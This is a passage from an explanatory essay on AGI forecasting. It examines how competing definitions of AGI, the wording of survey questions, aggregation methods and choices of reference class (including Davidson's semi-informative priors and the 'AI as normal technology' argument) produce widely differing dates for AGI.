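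Forecasts for different stages can be compatible even when they sound contradictory. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. They could both be right. Suppose that in 2030 a laboratory builds a system that can do nearly any office task but costs thirty times as much as an employee. By 2034 the system is as cheap as the employee. Hospitals, banks and courts then spend six years deciding who is liable for its mistakes, companies take another five to reorganize their work around it, and employment figures show a large effect in 2045.

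But anyone who accepts both forecasts must believe the gap will last about fifteen years, and people disagree about that too. Factories took decades to become much more productive after they began using electricity. ChatGPT, by contrast, reached 100 million users within two months, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that a capable enough AI might speed up its own adoption. Someone who expects adoption to take three years must reject at least one of the two forecasts.

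The effects could also come before AGI. An AI well short of AGI might automate enough narrow jobs to reduce employment, so a large effect on the labour market would not prove that AGI had arrived.

### One system, many verdicts

Suppose a company sells an AI that is better than any human at mathematics and coding, and about as good as a typical professional at other short computer tasks. It retains nothing between sessions, so it can't learn a job over months as a new employee would. It can't control a robot, and it costs twenty times as much as the equivalent human labour.

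| Definition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Probably fail | It outperforms people at only part of the work and can't learn most jobs |
| $100 billion in profit | Could pass | Only earnings matter |
| LEAP, two-part definition | Fail | It costs four times the limit and is not good enough outside mathematics and coding |
| LEAP, footnote | Fail | It does not beat the best humans at most tasks |
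| Metaculus, weak | Probably pass | The tests are short and have no cost limit |
| Metaculus, strong | Fail | It cannot assemble the model car |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Fail | Without lasting memory, it can score 90% at most |
| Google DeepMind's "Competent AGI" | Unclear | It reaches the median on most tasks, but may not meet the requirement to learn new skills |
| Transformative AI | Unclear | The result depends on what people do with it |

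Two people could agree about everything that this system can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

Each improvement would help the system meet different definitions. If it could control a robot, it would probably pass Metaculus's strong test but would come no closer to meeting Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. Lasting memory would remove the main doubt about calling it Competent AGI. A lower price would make a large economic effect more likely but would not be enough to satisfy LEAP. Forecasters who think robotics is the hardest remaining problem should therefore predict a later date for Metaculus's strong test than for Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, and those who think memory is harder should do the opposite.

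### Whether the disagreement is merely verbal

*Four Phases of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people who seem to disagree about AGI may be "simply referring to different concepts". It defines AGI as AI that performs at least as well as humans on a wide range of cognitive tasks. This definition has no upper limit, so people apply the term to everything from advanced chatbots to AI far beyond human understanding. Someone who says AGI is already here and someone who says it is decades away may therefore expect the same future.

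Definitions account for some of the spread. Metaculus's medians for its two questions were more than three years apart in October, although a similar number of people had answered each. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, full automation of labour (FAOL), the point at which every occupation could be fully automated, was forecast to come 69 years after HLMI.

Different definitions of AGI can't explain all of the disagreement, because forecasters also disagree when they forecast the same carefully described event. Sarma and colleagues write that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. For example, a 2025 LEAP question that did not mention AGI asked about AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The optimistic quarter of experts gave 81% and the pessimistic quarter 30%. If each expert thought the event equally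 likely in every year until it happened, 81% over fifteen years would imply an even chance after about six years, around 2032, and 30% would imply one after about 29 years, around 2055.

The forecasts of the AI Futures Project and LEAP also differ in a way that definitions can't easily explain, because the group with the harder target has the earlier date. Leaving aside the conditions attached to each forecast, the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat the top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, while the LEAP experts' median date for AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional is 2050. LEAP's requirements for price and sale might delay its kind of AGI somewhat, but hardly by twenty years.

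How much the choice of definition matters also depends on how quickly people expect AI to improve. If AI goes from matching an average professional to surpassing every human within a year, it will meet nearly all the definitions at about the same time, and the choice between them will hardly matter. If it improves slowly and unevenly, it could meet them decades apart. Metaculus users expect superintelligence about 28 months after weak AGI, with a range from eight months to almost ten years. Counting 28 months from the site's September 2027 median for weak AGI gives January 2030, which is earlier than its October 2030 median for the strong version. This calculation is rough, because medians do not add exactly and different people answered the questions. The mismatch may mean that some users expect superintelligence to arrive before robots that can build a model car, or only that nobody checked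 the forecasts for consistency.

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that the field should drop AGI as a research target, and lists definitions that have little in common. Gary Marcus asks for resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's, while Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar ask for AI that is better than the smartest humans at every cognitive skill. *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) complains that hype has turned the term into a Rorschach test, but keeps it and adds another definition, a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Asking for AGI's date makes little sense if it is not "a moment in time", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that it no longer seemed like one, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports.

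Forecasts of specific abilities are often more useful than forecasts of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, or to run a cyber campaign against a power grid, could arrive before AGI. A government preparing for either needs a forecast of that ability. Sarma and colleagues report that in war games in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

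An AI can hit a specific target without being able to do much else. A system could pass all four of Metaculus's tests for weakly general AI and still be useless as an accountant. Someone deciding whether to train for a new career needs to know about many abilities at once, and "AGI" was supposed to summarize them. A forecaster could keep the term as a summary and add separate dates for when AI will outperform most professionals at short tasks, learn a job over several months, control a robot, and cost less than a person.

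## How the wording and form of a question change the answer

Even people who have the same event in mind can give very different dates for it, depending on how the question is asked. The best evidence comes from the AI Impacts surveys, because AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different wordings of some questions. Large random groups should hold similar views on average, so a big difference between their answers must come mostly from the questions.

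### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. In 2022, 738 researchers took part, all of whom had published at NeurIPS or ICML. In 2023, AI Impacts added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 people and received 2,778 responses. It puts the 2023 response rate at 15% and says the 2016 rate was somewhat higher. A rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey this large, since an earlier analysis of 199 surveys suggests a rate of about 10% for those sent to more than 20,000 people.

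The larger pool of respondents probably did not cause the thirteen-year drop in the forecast date for HLMI between 2022 and 2023. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues had similar opinions to those from the original two.

AI Impacts uses two versions of a question to ask when machines will surpass people at all work. In 2023, 1,714 respondents answered the version about tasks, which asks when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist. HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered the version about occupations, which asks about full automation of labor (FAOL). FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines can do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". AI Impacts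 told both groups to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted as a juror.

| Survey | Even chance of HLMI by | Even chance of FAOL by | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is too large and persistent to be explained by which respondents happened to get which question. But the two dates don't always move together. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 28 years later. Someone who saw only the FAOL dates would have concluded that researchers had become much more pessimistic about progress, even though their HLMI forecasts had hardly changed.

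Between 2022 and 2023, the expected wait fell by about a third for both full automation of labor (FAOL) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), from 142 years to 93 for FAOL and from 37 to 24 for HLMI. The FAOL date came 48 years closer and the HLMI date only 13 because the wait for FAOL was much longer to begin with.

### Whether the 69-year gap makes sense

Both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so the decades that companies, courts and customers might take to hand over every job should not explain why FAOL comes later. The FAOL definition adds that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply". Full automation of labour would therefore count as achieved if every job could be automated, even if none had been. Some respondents may have considered adoption despite the instruction.

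Suppose HLMI has arrived, so that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Could there still be an occupation they could not fill? An occupation is either one large task or a collection of smaller ones. If being a surgeon is one large task, we have already assumed that machines can do it. AI Impacts' wording supports this reading, since it calls an occupation "the task".

If a surgeon's job is a collection of tasks, machines can do all of it once high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives. That includes deciding what to do next, noticing when a plan is failing and explaining the result to the family. These might seem to make the job more than its parts, but they are also tasks, and HLMI would not have arrived if machines could not do them.

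The cost condition leaves a small loophole, because machines could be cheaper than a person at every task in a job but not at the job as a whole. For example, an employer might pay a person $400 a day for a job made up of 20 tasks, or $20 a task. If a different specialized machine could do each task for $15, the machines together would cost $300. But if handing the work from one machine to the next cost $6, the 19 handovers would add $114 and bring the total to $414, which is more than the person's pay.

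This could keep the two dates apart for a while, but hardly for 69 years. Designing a machine that does the whole job, or making the handovers cheaper, is an engineering task, and once HLMI exists, machines can do such tasks better and more cheaply than people. Anyone defending the full gap would have to believe that machines better than every engineer would need most of a century to combine abilities they already have.

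On the plain meaning of the words, full automation should come at the same time as HLMI or very soon after. It could come earlier, because some tasks may not be part of anyone's job. One person cannot coherently forecast the two events 69 years apart.

Different people answered the two questions, however, so the field's combined opinion is inconsistent even though no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. Because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, those who gave the early date would probably have given a much later one if asked about occupations.

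Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but they point out several differences that could matter. Respondents may not see the two events as closely connected. Also, only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so someone who fears a major war or a ban on AI research could consistently give a later date for FAOL.

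The published figures suggest that this explains only part of the difference. In 2023 the combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so a straight line between them gives about 30% by 2037. FAOL had only a 10% chance by 2037. If disruption were the whole explanation, and always prevented FAOL, then:

chance of FAOL by 2037 = chance of no disruption × chance of HLMI by 2037 without disruption

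10% = chance of no disruption × 30%

The chance of no disruption would have to be one in three. Few researchers can have thought there was a two-in-three chance that some disaster would derail science within fourteen years.

The questions that came before FAOL may have had a larger effect. AI Impacts first asked when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. It then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, and to say when that would happen, before asking about all occupations. Respondents had therefore already put a date on a very hard case, and full automation cannot come before the hardest occupation is automatable. No such questions came before the HLMI question, and some respondents may have read "every task" as "nearly every task I can think of", although we can't tell from the survey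 whether they did.

If this explanation is right, respondents may have considered the FAOL date more carefully than the other date, because they had thought about particular jobs. But concentrating on one difficult occupation could lead them to forget that AI might speed up the remaining research.

Grace and colleagues also used a third method, asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate gave a median wait of 19 years, much closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This is weak evidence for the earlier date, because the method ignores any acceleration and each researcher considered a single area of AI, which could reach human level long before machines can do everything.

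### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts also varied the form of its questions about dates. It gave half the respondents fixed probabilities and asked in how many years the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. It gave the other half fixed numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 50, and asked for the chance of HLMI within each. Each respondent got the same form throughout the survey.

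Both forms of the question concern the same probability distribution, so a person who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" to one and "50%" to the other. But the answers differed greatly. In 2023, respondents asked for years at fixed probabilities gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 17 years, or by about 2040. Those asked for probabilities at fixed years gave it an even chance within 34 years, or by about 2057. The headline date of 2047 combines the two groups, so it depends on AI Impacts' decision to use both forms equally.

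The fixed-years form also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is that very unsure people give low or middling percentages for whatever years they see. Another is that asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that HLMI will almost certainly happen, while asking about the next 50 years lets respondents stay doubtful throughout. Neither form is obviously the right one.

The 17-year difference is as large as the gap between AI Impacts' respondents and the younger AI professionals who typically expected HLMI by 2030. Wording alone could therefore make two surveys disagree by that much. It would not explain all of this gap, because even with the fixed-probabilities form, AI Impacts' respondents gave a date ten years later than the younger group did.

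Framing can't explain the shift between 2022 and 2023 either. Even the longer of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was shorter than the 37 years that the 2022 respondents gave with both forms combined. Comparing answers to the same questions over time is safer than taking any one date literally.

Comparing surveys that different people answered can also hide a change in opinion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, in which newly contacted researchers gave human-level machine intelligence an even chance by 2060, almost the same date as in 2016. But the researchers who had also answered in 2016 moved their combined date from 2062 to 2076.

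For very unlikely events, the form of the question can matter far more. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the risk of human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered with odds of "1 in X", next to examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Dates for AGI usually depend on probabilities between 10% and 90%, so this problem probably affects them much less.

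### Turning many answers into one date

Each respondent gives AI Impacts only three points, such as a 10% chance within 10 years, 50% within 25 and 90% within 60. AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's points to get a probability for every year. A gamma distribution is a curve for waiting times, with one parameter that sets its shape and another that stretches it over a longer or shorter period. AI Impacts then averages everyone's probabilities for each year, and the headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

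AI Impacts has also published a reanalysis by Tom Adamczewski, who points out that fitting the curves and combining them both involve judgement. Curve fitting matters most when the headline date falls outside the period covered by respondents' answers. For example, a hypothetical respondent might give FAOL a 5% chance within 10 years, 10% within 20 and 25% within 50. The date when the chance reaches 50% then depends on the choice of curve. A gamma distribution that fits the three points reaches 50% after about 115 years. A lognormal distribution, another common choice for waiting times, fits them nearly as well but reaches 50% after about 150.

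A gamma distribution also rises towards 100%, so AI Impacts treats every respondent as certain that the event will eventually happen. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that it will never happen has no median date, but the fitted curve gives them one.

This weakness affects FAOL more than HLMI. The 2116 date was 93 years away, but the fixed-years form usually covered only the next 50 years. For many of the people who got that form, the median must therefore come from the shape of the curve rather than from an answer they gave. People who got the fixed-probabilities form did give a year for 50%, but few people can have a firm opinion about events a century away.

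Averaging creates a different problem, because a minority with extreme views can determine the early part of the combined curve. Suppose one researcher in ten gives HLMI a 91% chance by 2027 and the others give it 1%. The average is 10%, the survey's actual figure for that year, but no one in the group gave that answer. "Researchers give HLMI a 10% chance by 2027" could therefore mean that many researchers think it is unlikely but possible, or that a few think it is very likely. The median in this example would be 1%, which doesn't reflect the minority's view at all.

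The margin of error around the curve does not help tell these cases apart. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which Grace and colleagues attribute to more people answering. A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the average opinion even if individual opinions differ as much as before.

Adamczewski also combined the HLMI and FAOL answers, weighting the two questions equally although fewer people had answered the FAOL question. In this analysis, the median expert gives a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance that it will be by 2103. The usual headline from the same survey is a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, so a reader could find a probability of either 20% or 50% for almost the same date, based on the same researchers' answers.

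The pooled figure has the advantage of using the answers to both questions, which mean nearly the same thing. But if respondents misunderstood one of them, the misunderstanding also affects the pooled result. Publishing both dates with the wording of each question at least lets readers see how unsettled the answer is.

*Forecasting AI Progress* gives 2058 as the HLMI date from the 2016 survey, while Grace and colleagues give 2061. This small difference perhaps comes from how the two teams processed the answers.

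### A share of votes reported as a probability

A number from LEAP's early question about the speed of progress changed meaning between the questionnaire and the announcement. The Forecasting Research Institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and some household robots can load a dishwasher. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The "moderate" scenario lies between them.

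Panelists predicted what share of the panel would later choose each scenario as the best match. The average expert predicted 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". The Forecasting Research Institute's original announcement presented these figures as the chances of the scenarios themselves.

An expected share of votes and a probability are different quantities. The expected share is the average of the shares that would choose "rapid" in each possible future, weighted by the probability of that future. One panelist might see a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and otherwise expect nobody to. The expected share and the chance that "rapid" will win the vote are then both 23%. Another might see a 30% chance that 70% of the panel will choose "rapid" and a 70% chance that only 3% will. The expected share is still about 23%, but "rapid" has a 30% chance of winning.

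With three options, the winner needs more than a third of the votes, so an expected share of 23% is compatible with any chance of winning from zero to about 69% (0.23 ÷ ⅓). Without more information, nobody can work out the panelists' probabilities from their answers.

The panelists also may not all have calculated an expected share. A panelist who sees a 51% chance of unmistakably rapid progress and a 49% chance of almost none could answer 51%, the average over the two futures, or 100%, the most likely result of the vote. The institute's average may mix both kinds of answer.

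Critics raised this objection in November 2025. One of the report's authors at first defended the use of probabilities, provided that the institute added the words "best matching". The author explained that the institute asked about votes because it can reward accurate predictions of them, even though no neutral judge can say which scenario came true. This is a good reason to ask the question, but the answer still isn't a probability. By early December the institute had corrected both the report and the announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

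Another criticism was that even the "slow" scenario, the lowest option available, includes a good deal of progress. Metaculus users, who tend to expect fast progress, did not expect household robots like those in the scenario until the middle of 2032. The same author replied that panelists only had to choose the closest match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. The author added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. If so, people who disagreed about what AI could do in 2025 might have chosen the same scenario for opposite reasons.

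In a later question about AGI, LEAP asks directly for the chance that most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which avoids the confusion between votes and probabilities.

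## Which past cases AI is compared with

Many forecasters start from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the development of AI, and ask how long those cases took or how often they succeeded. Even forecasters who agree on a definition and answer the same question can choose very different cases. Someone who compares AI with electricity will usually expect its effects to take decades, while someone who compares the next language models with the last few will expect large changes very soon.

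### The reference class problem

Suppose an insurer wants to estimate a 60-year-old woman's chance of dying within ten years. She smokes and cycles 100 miles a week. The death rate might be 7% among all women of her age, 15% among the smokers and 3% among the keen cyclists (the numbers are invented). She belongs to all three groups, and nothing in the records shows which rate to use for her. The insurer could look only at smokers who cycle that far, but there may be just a dozen of them, and she will differ from them in other ways. If the insurer keeps narrowing the group, eventually only she is left, and there is no one else from whom to calculate a death rate.

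Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this problem affects every account of probability that gives real guidance about what to expect, including some that treat probability as a degree of belief. Philosophers had long treated it as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek's partial solution is to make every probability conditional. The woman has one chance of dying given that she smokes and another given that she cycles, and the two don't contradict each other. But Hájek concedes that the insurer still has to decide which one to act on.

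*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once. An insurer with a million customers can check its predictions in one group after another and correct those that fail. The paper acknowledges that these methods can't settle an individual case. The first arrival of AGI is a single event, so forecasters don't have a large set of similar predictions to check.

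The psychologist Daniel Kahneman drew a closely related distinction between the inside view and the outside view. A couple planning a new kitchen take the inside view if they add up the time the plumber, electrician and tiler will need and get six weeks. They take the outside view if they ask how long their neighbours' kitchens took and learn that it was four months. The outside view allows for delays that nobody thought of, but it leaves out useful information, such as the fact that this couple's cupboards have already arrived. The two views overlap, because choosing a close match among past cases requires knowing the details of the present one.

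### Failed predictions about AI

One set of past cases is earlier predictions of human-level AI, which researchers have made since the field began in the 1950s. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, who found that forecasters tend to put it 15 to 25 years away no matter when they make the forecast, though the data were limited. People who rely on these cases discount any date given with confidence.

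The pattern of forecasters always placing AGI 20 years away gives less support to late dates than it might seem to. If forecasters say "20 years" whatever the state of the technology, their answers are not evidence of when AGI will come, or that it is far away. Recent forecasts also don't fit the pattern of a constant 20-year wait. The wait implied by the Metaculus median for general AI shrank from about 40 years in 2020 to less than four by early December 2026.

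Sceptics have made failed predictions too. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe how Theodore Modis, who studies growth curves, fitted an S-curve to the early spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72%. In the United States it has reached about 92%. Their example of the opposite error is the historian Henry Adams, who had started from the doubling rate of coal extraction and predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

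A narrower class consists of earlier AI booms, such as the 1980s boom in expert systems, which were programs that followed rules supplied by specialists. Sarma and colleagues think the present boom differs in scale. The most ambitious project of the earlier period, a knowledge base called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade, whereas large technology companies now spend over $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure. This exaggerates the difference because it compares one project with a whole industry. Sarma and colleagues also accept that companies may be spending because they fear falling behind, rather than because they are convinced AGI is near.

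### Earlier technologies and revolutions

A general-purpose technology has many uses and raises productivity throughout the economy. The IMF (2025) gives electricity and information technology as examples. Electricity shows why such technologies can take decades to have their full effect. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who replaced only the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the work, which usually meant waiting for a new factory.

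Forecasters who compare AI with the adoption of past technologies expect slow economic effects. But this comparison is little help in predicting when AGI will first exist, because it concerns what people do with a technology after its invention.

People who expect AI to transform society more often compare it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whom Fisher and Severini discuss at length, looks for a single pattern in all of history. He thinks progress in each technology speeds up and then levels off, but its successors rise more steeply, so overall progress is exponential. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

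The same history can support a much slower forecast. Fisher and Severini cite economic research suggesting that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, society needs to double its research effort every 13 years to keep progress steady. They conclude that forecasts for AI depend more on philosophical assumptions about history than on the technology. That seems right for great revolutions, of which there have been only two or so, but too strong for the speed at which companies adopt AI, which researchers can measure.

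The narrowest comparison is with the recent record of language models. Sarma and colleagues report that the best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% by 2024. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, scores rose from about 8% in the first results to 37% by early 2026. A forecaster who starts from this record will expect AI to overcome its remaining weaknesses at a similar pace.

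Cases in this class resemble the next model far more than an electric motor does. However, researchers tend to choose tests that are slightly too hard for current models and easy to score, so the record leaves out many abilities that are difficult to test. It also covers only a few years.

### Turning a class into a probability

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) shows how to turn a reference class into a forecast. A prior is a probability someone holds before considering further evidence. Davidson's priors are based only on how hard comparable projects usually are, how much effort has gone into AI, and the fact that nobody has yet built AGI. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than the human.

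Davidson begins with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for someone who knows nothing about an event except how often it has happened. The rule counts each year of research as a trial and adds two imaginary earlier trials, one success and one failure. The chance of success in the first year is therefore 1/2. Applied to AI, the rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years of 1956, which is absurd. The result also depends on the length of a trial, and using months instead of years would raise it to 99%.

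Davidson's remedy is to choose a much smaller chance of success in the first year, *f*. If *f* is 1/300, the calculation starts as if there had already been 300 trials with one success. Each real year without AGI adds another failure:

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (1/*f* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of years of failure. To get the chance of success within the next *m* years, multiply the chances of failing in each of them and subtract the result from one. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves:

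chance of success within *m* years = *m* ÷ (1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1)

From 1956 to 2026, 70 years passed without AGI. If *f* is 1/300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10 ÷ (300 + 70 + 9), or 2.6%. If *f* is 1/100, it is 10 ÷ 179, or 5.6%.

Davidson made the same calculation from the end of 2020, with 64 years of failure and 16 years left until the end of 2036. The formula gives 16 ÷ 379 (4.2%) and 16 ÷ 179 (8.9%), which match the published figures. The chance for 2036 has fallen since then almost entirely because fewer years remain. With *f* at 1/300, six more years of failure lowered the chance for a single year only from 1/364 to 1/370. Someone who always thought AGI would be very hard should not lower their estimate much after 70 years without it.

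The choice of *f* matters far more, and Davidson bases it on four reference classes. The last column below shows the formula's result for the ten years after 2026.

| Reference class | Davidson's value for *f* | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 at the lowest; 1/300 on a cautious estimate; 1/50 on an optimistic one | 0.3%; 2.6%; 7.8% |
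| Technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Developments that transform work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 4.0% |

Davidson regards the first class as the most relevant. It is based on 11 scientific and technological successes with a median completion time of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, which is why the cautious estimate is much lower than the optimistic one. Davidson considers the mathematical class the least relevant, although it has the best data. Its rate also comes from a time when only humans were working on the conjectures.

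The estimate from the third class depends heavily on the method of counting. Davidson assumes that two transformative events have occurred. If these were the agricultural and industrial revolutions, the average rate over roughly 12,000 years is 1/6,000 per year. Davidson instead gets 1/130 by assuming that such events are more likely in years with more technological progress, which gives modern years much more weight than ancient ones.

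Davidson settles on a range for *f* of 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the best single guess. If *f* is 1/300, someone in 1956 should have given AGI an even chance of arriving by about 2255, or by about 2055 if *f* is 1/100.

Davidson's method does not require each trial to be a real attempt that might have produced AGI, and 1956 was not one. A forecaster can choose *f* by asking how likely a field like this is to succeed within, say, a century, and the answer will hardly change if the trials last a month instead of a year. This answers a commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum post about the method, who objects that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" of AGI. It is harder to answer the objection that similar fields are too few and too different to show how likely success is.

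### Counting compute instead of years

Counting calendar years assumes that as much effort went into AI in 1960 as in 2025, so Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system. The count runs from the compute one dollar would buy in 1956 to the compute used for GPT-3 in 2020, which cost about $4.6 million. The price of compute also fell by a factor of about 100 billion over that period, so the largest amount grew by a factor of nearly 500 quadrillion. That is about 4,100 increases of 1%, or an average of 64 a year. At the recent growth rate of about fivefold a year, there are 162 a year.

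Each trial now needs a much smaller chance of success. To convert the yearly value, Davidson assumes that the total amount of research in a typical field grows by 4.3% a year, and that one doubling of all AI research so far is worth about five doublings of compute. A yearly chance of 1/300 then becomes roughly 1/6,300 for each 1% increase in compute. Davidson's chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036, which was 4.2% when each trial was a year, becomes 7% if spending on the largest training run rises to $100 million and 13% if it rises to $100 billion. (One table heading gives the larger amount as $100 million too, but the results below it fit $100 billion.)

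To bring this up to date, suppose that compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That adds about 970 failures. The chance of AGI in the next ten years then depends on what happens to compute:

| Growth of the largest training runs after 2026 | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|
| Fivefold a year for ten years | 12% |
| Fivefold a year for three years, then doubling every two years | 6% |
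| Doubling every two years throughout | 3% |

The first row is not realistic, because ten years of fivefold annual growth would multiply compute by nearly ten million. Even if compute prices fell as fast as Davidson expected, spending would have to rise about 500,000-fold, and a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost several times the annual output of the world economy. Counting compute therefore supports optimism about the next few years, followed by a long decline, unless something other than compute starts to drive progress.

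Davidson's central estimate from compute is higher, at a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, mostly because it gives half the weight to a much later starting date. Davidson reasons that early computers were far too weak to run anything like a human mind, so failures on them are no evidence that AGI is hard. Combining the estimates from years, researchers and compute, and allowing a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson estimates an 8% chance by 2036 and considers anything from 1% to 18% plausible.

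By design, none of these figures takes into account what AI can do. Davidson warned in 2021 that this made the near-term chances too high, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. In late 2026, the same omission probably makes them too low.

For the evidence of current models' abilities to raise the chance of AGI within ten years from 2.6% to 50%, those abilities must be about 37 times as likely to appear in a world where AGI arrives in that time as in one where it doesn't. If the starting estimate is 12%, they need to be only about seven times as likely. Someone who thinks that language models could easily have become this good and then stalled might put the ratio at three, which would raise 2.6% only to about 7.5%. Two people who start from the same reference class can therefore reach very different forecasts, and they have to take the inside view to settle their disagreement.

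### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist at Princeton, make the best-known argument for comparing AI with electricity and the internet. They first set it out in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity as normal. They mean that people and institutions will shape what AI does to society, as they did with earlier technologies. Their argument has five main premises:

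1. *AI affects society in stages, each with its own speed.* Researchers invent methods such as language models, companies turn them into products, and people adopt the products. Organizations then change the way they work.
2. *The effects come from use.* An AI system that nobody deploys has few benefits or harms, however capable it is.
3. *People, organizations and institutions change slowly.* In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, they say that this has limited the spread of general-purpose technologies for two centuries.
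4. *Slow adoption also slows invention.* In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan argues that AI has learned what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades.
5. *Many of the limits on AI's power lie outside AI.* An AI system can't remove them by improving its own design.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They call this their median expectation and give no probabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

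Almost everyone who expects AGI soon can accept the first two premises. The argument depends mostly on the third and fifth, which are the reasons to expect a long delay, rather than just some delay, between AI's abilities and its effects.

Some critics object mainly to the word "normal". *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, says that Narayanan foresees AI that company heads could consult on most of their big decisions, and doubts that anything so capable would be normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI will spread slowly in safety-critical work but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay plays down AI's impact. Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this, saying that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

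The more serious objection is that AI could speed up its own adoption. Electric motors couldn't redesign the factories that used them, but a capable AI could write the software that connects it to a company's records, reorganize the work and train the staff. It could also help someone start a new company with no old habits to change. The history of electricity would then be a poor guide, because the slowest part of adopting electricity was the kind of work a capable AI could do.

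How much this matters depends on what causes the delay. Suppose a hospital system would normally take ten years to adopt an AI doctor, with six years for software, records and training, and four for clinical trials and deciding who is liable for mistakes. If AI does the first kind of work ten times as fast, adoption takes 4.6 years, and even if it does that work instantly, adoption still takes four. Narayanan and Kapoor's fifth premise amounts to claiming that the second kind of delay is large, which is plausible for hospitals but much less so for online shops.

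### What adoption looks like so far

The early evidence fits the claim that many people can use a technology before it has much effect on the economy. Narayanan's slides report that about 40% of US adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, and that it raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the productivity range are exactly a quarter of the corresponding shares of work hours. The productivity figure therefore looks like a calculation that assumes AI makes people 25% more productive in the hours they use it, not a measurement of output. It also predates the much more independent agents of 2026.

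Programming is a better test because programmers adopted AI early and face few regulatory barriers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

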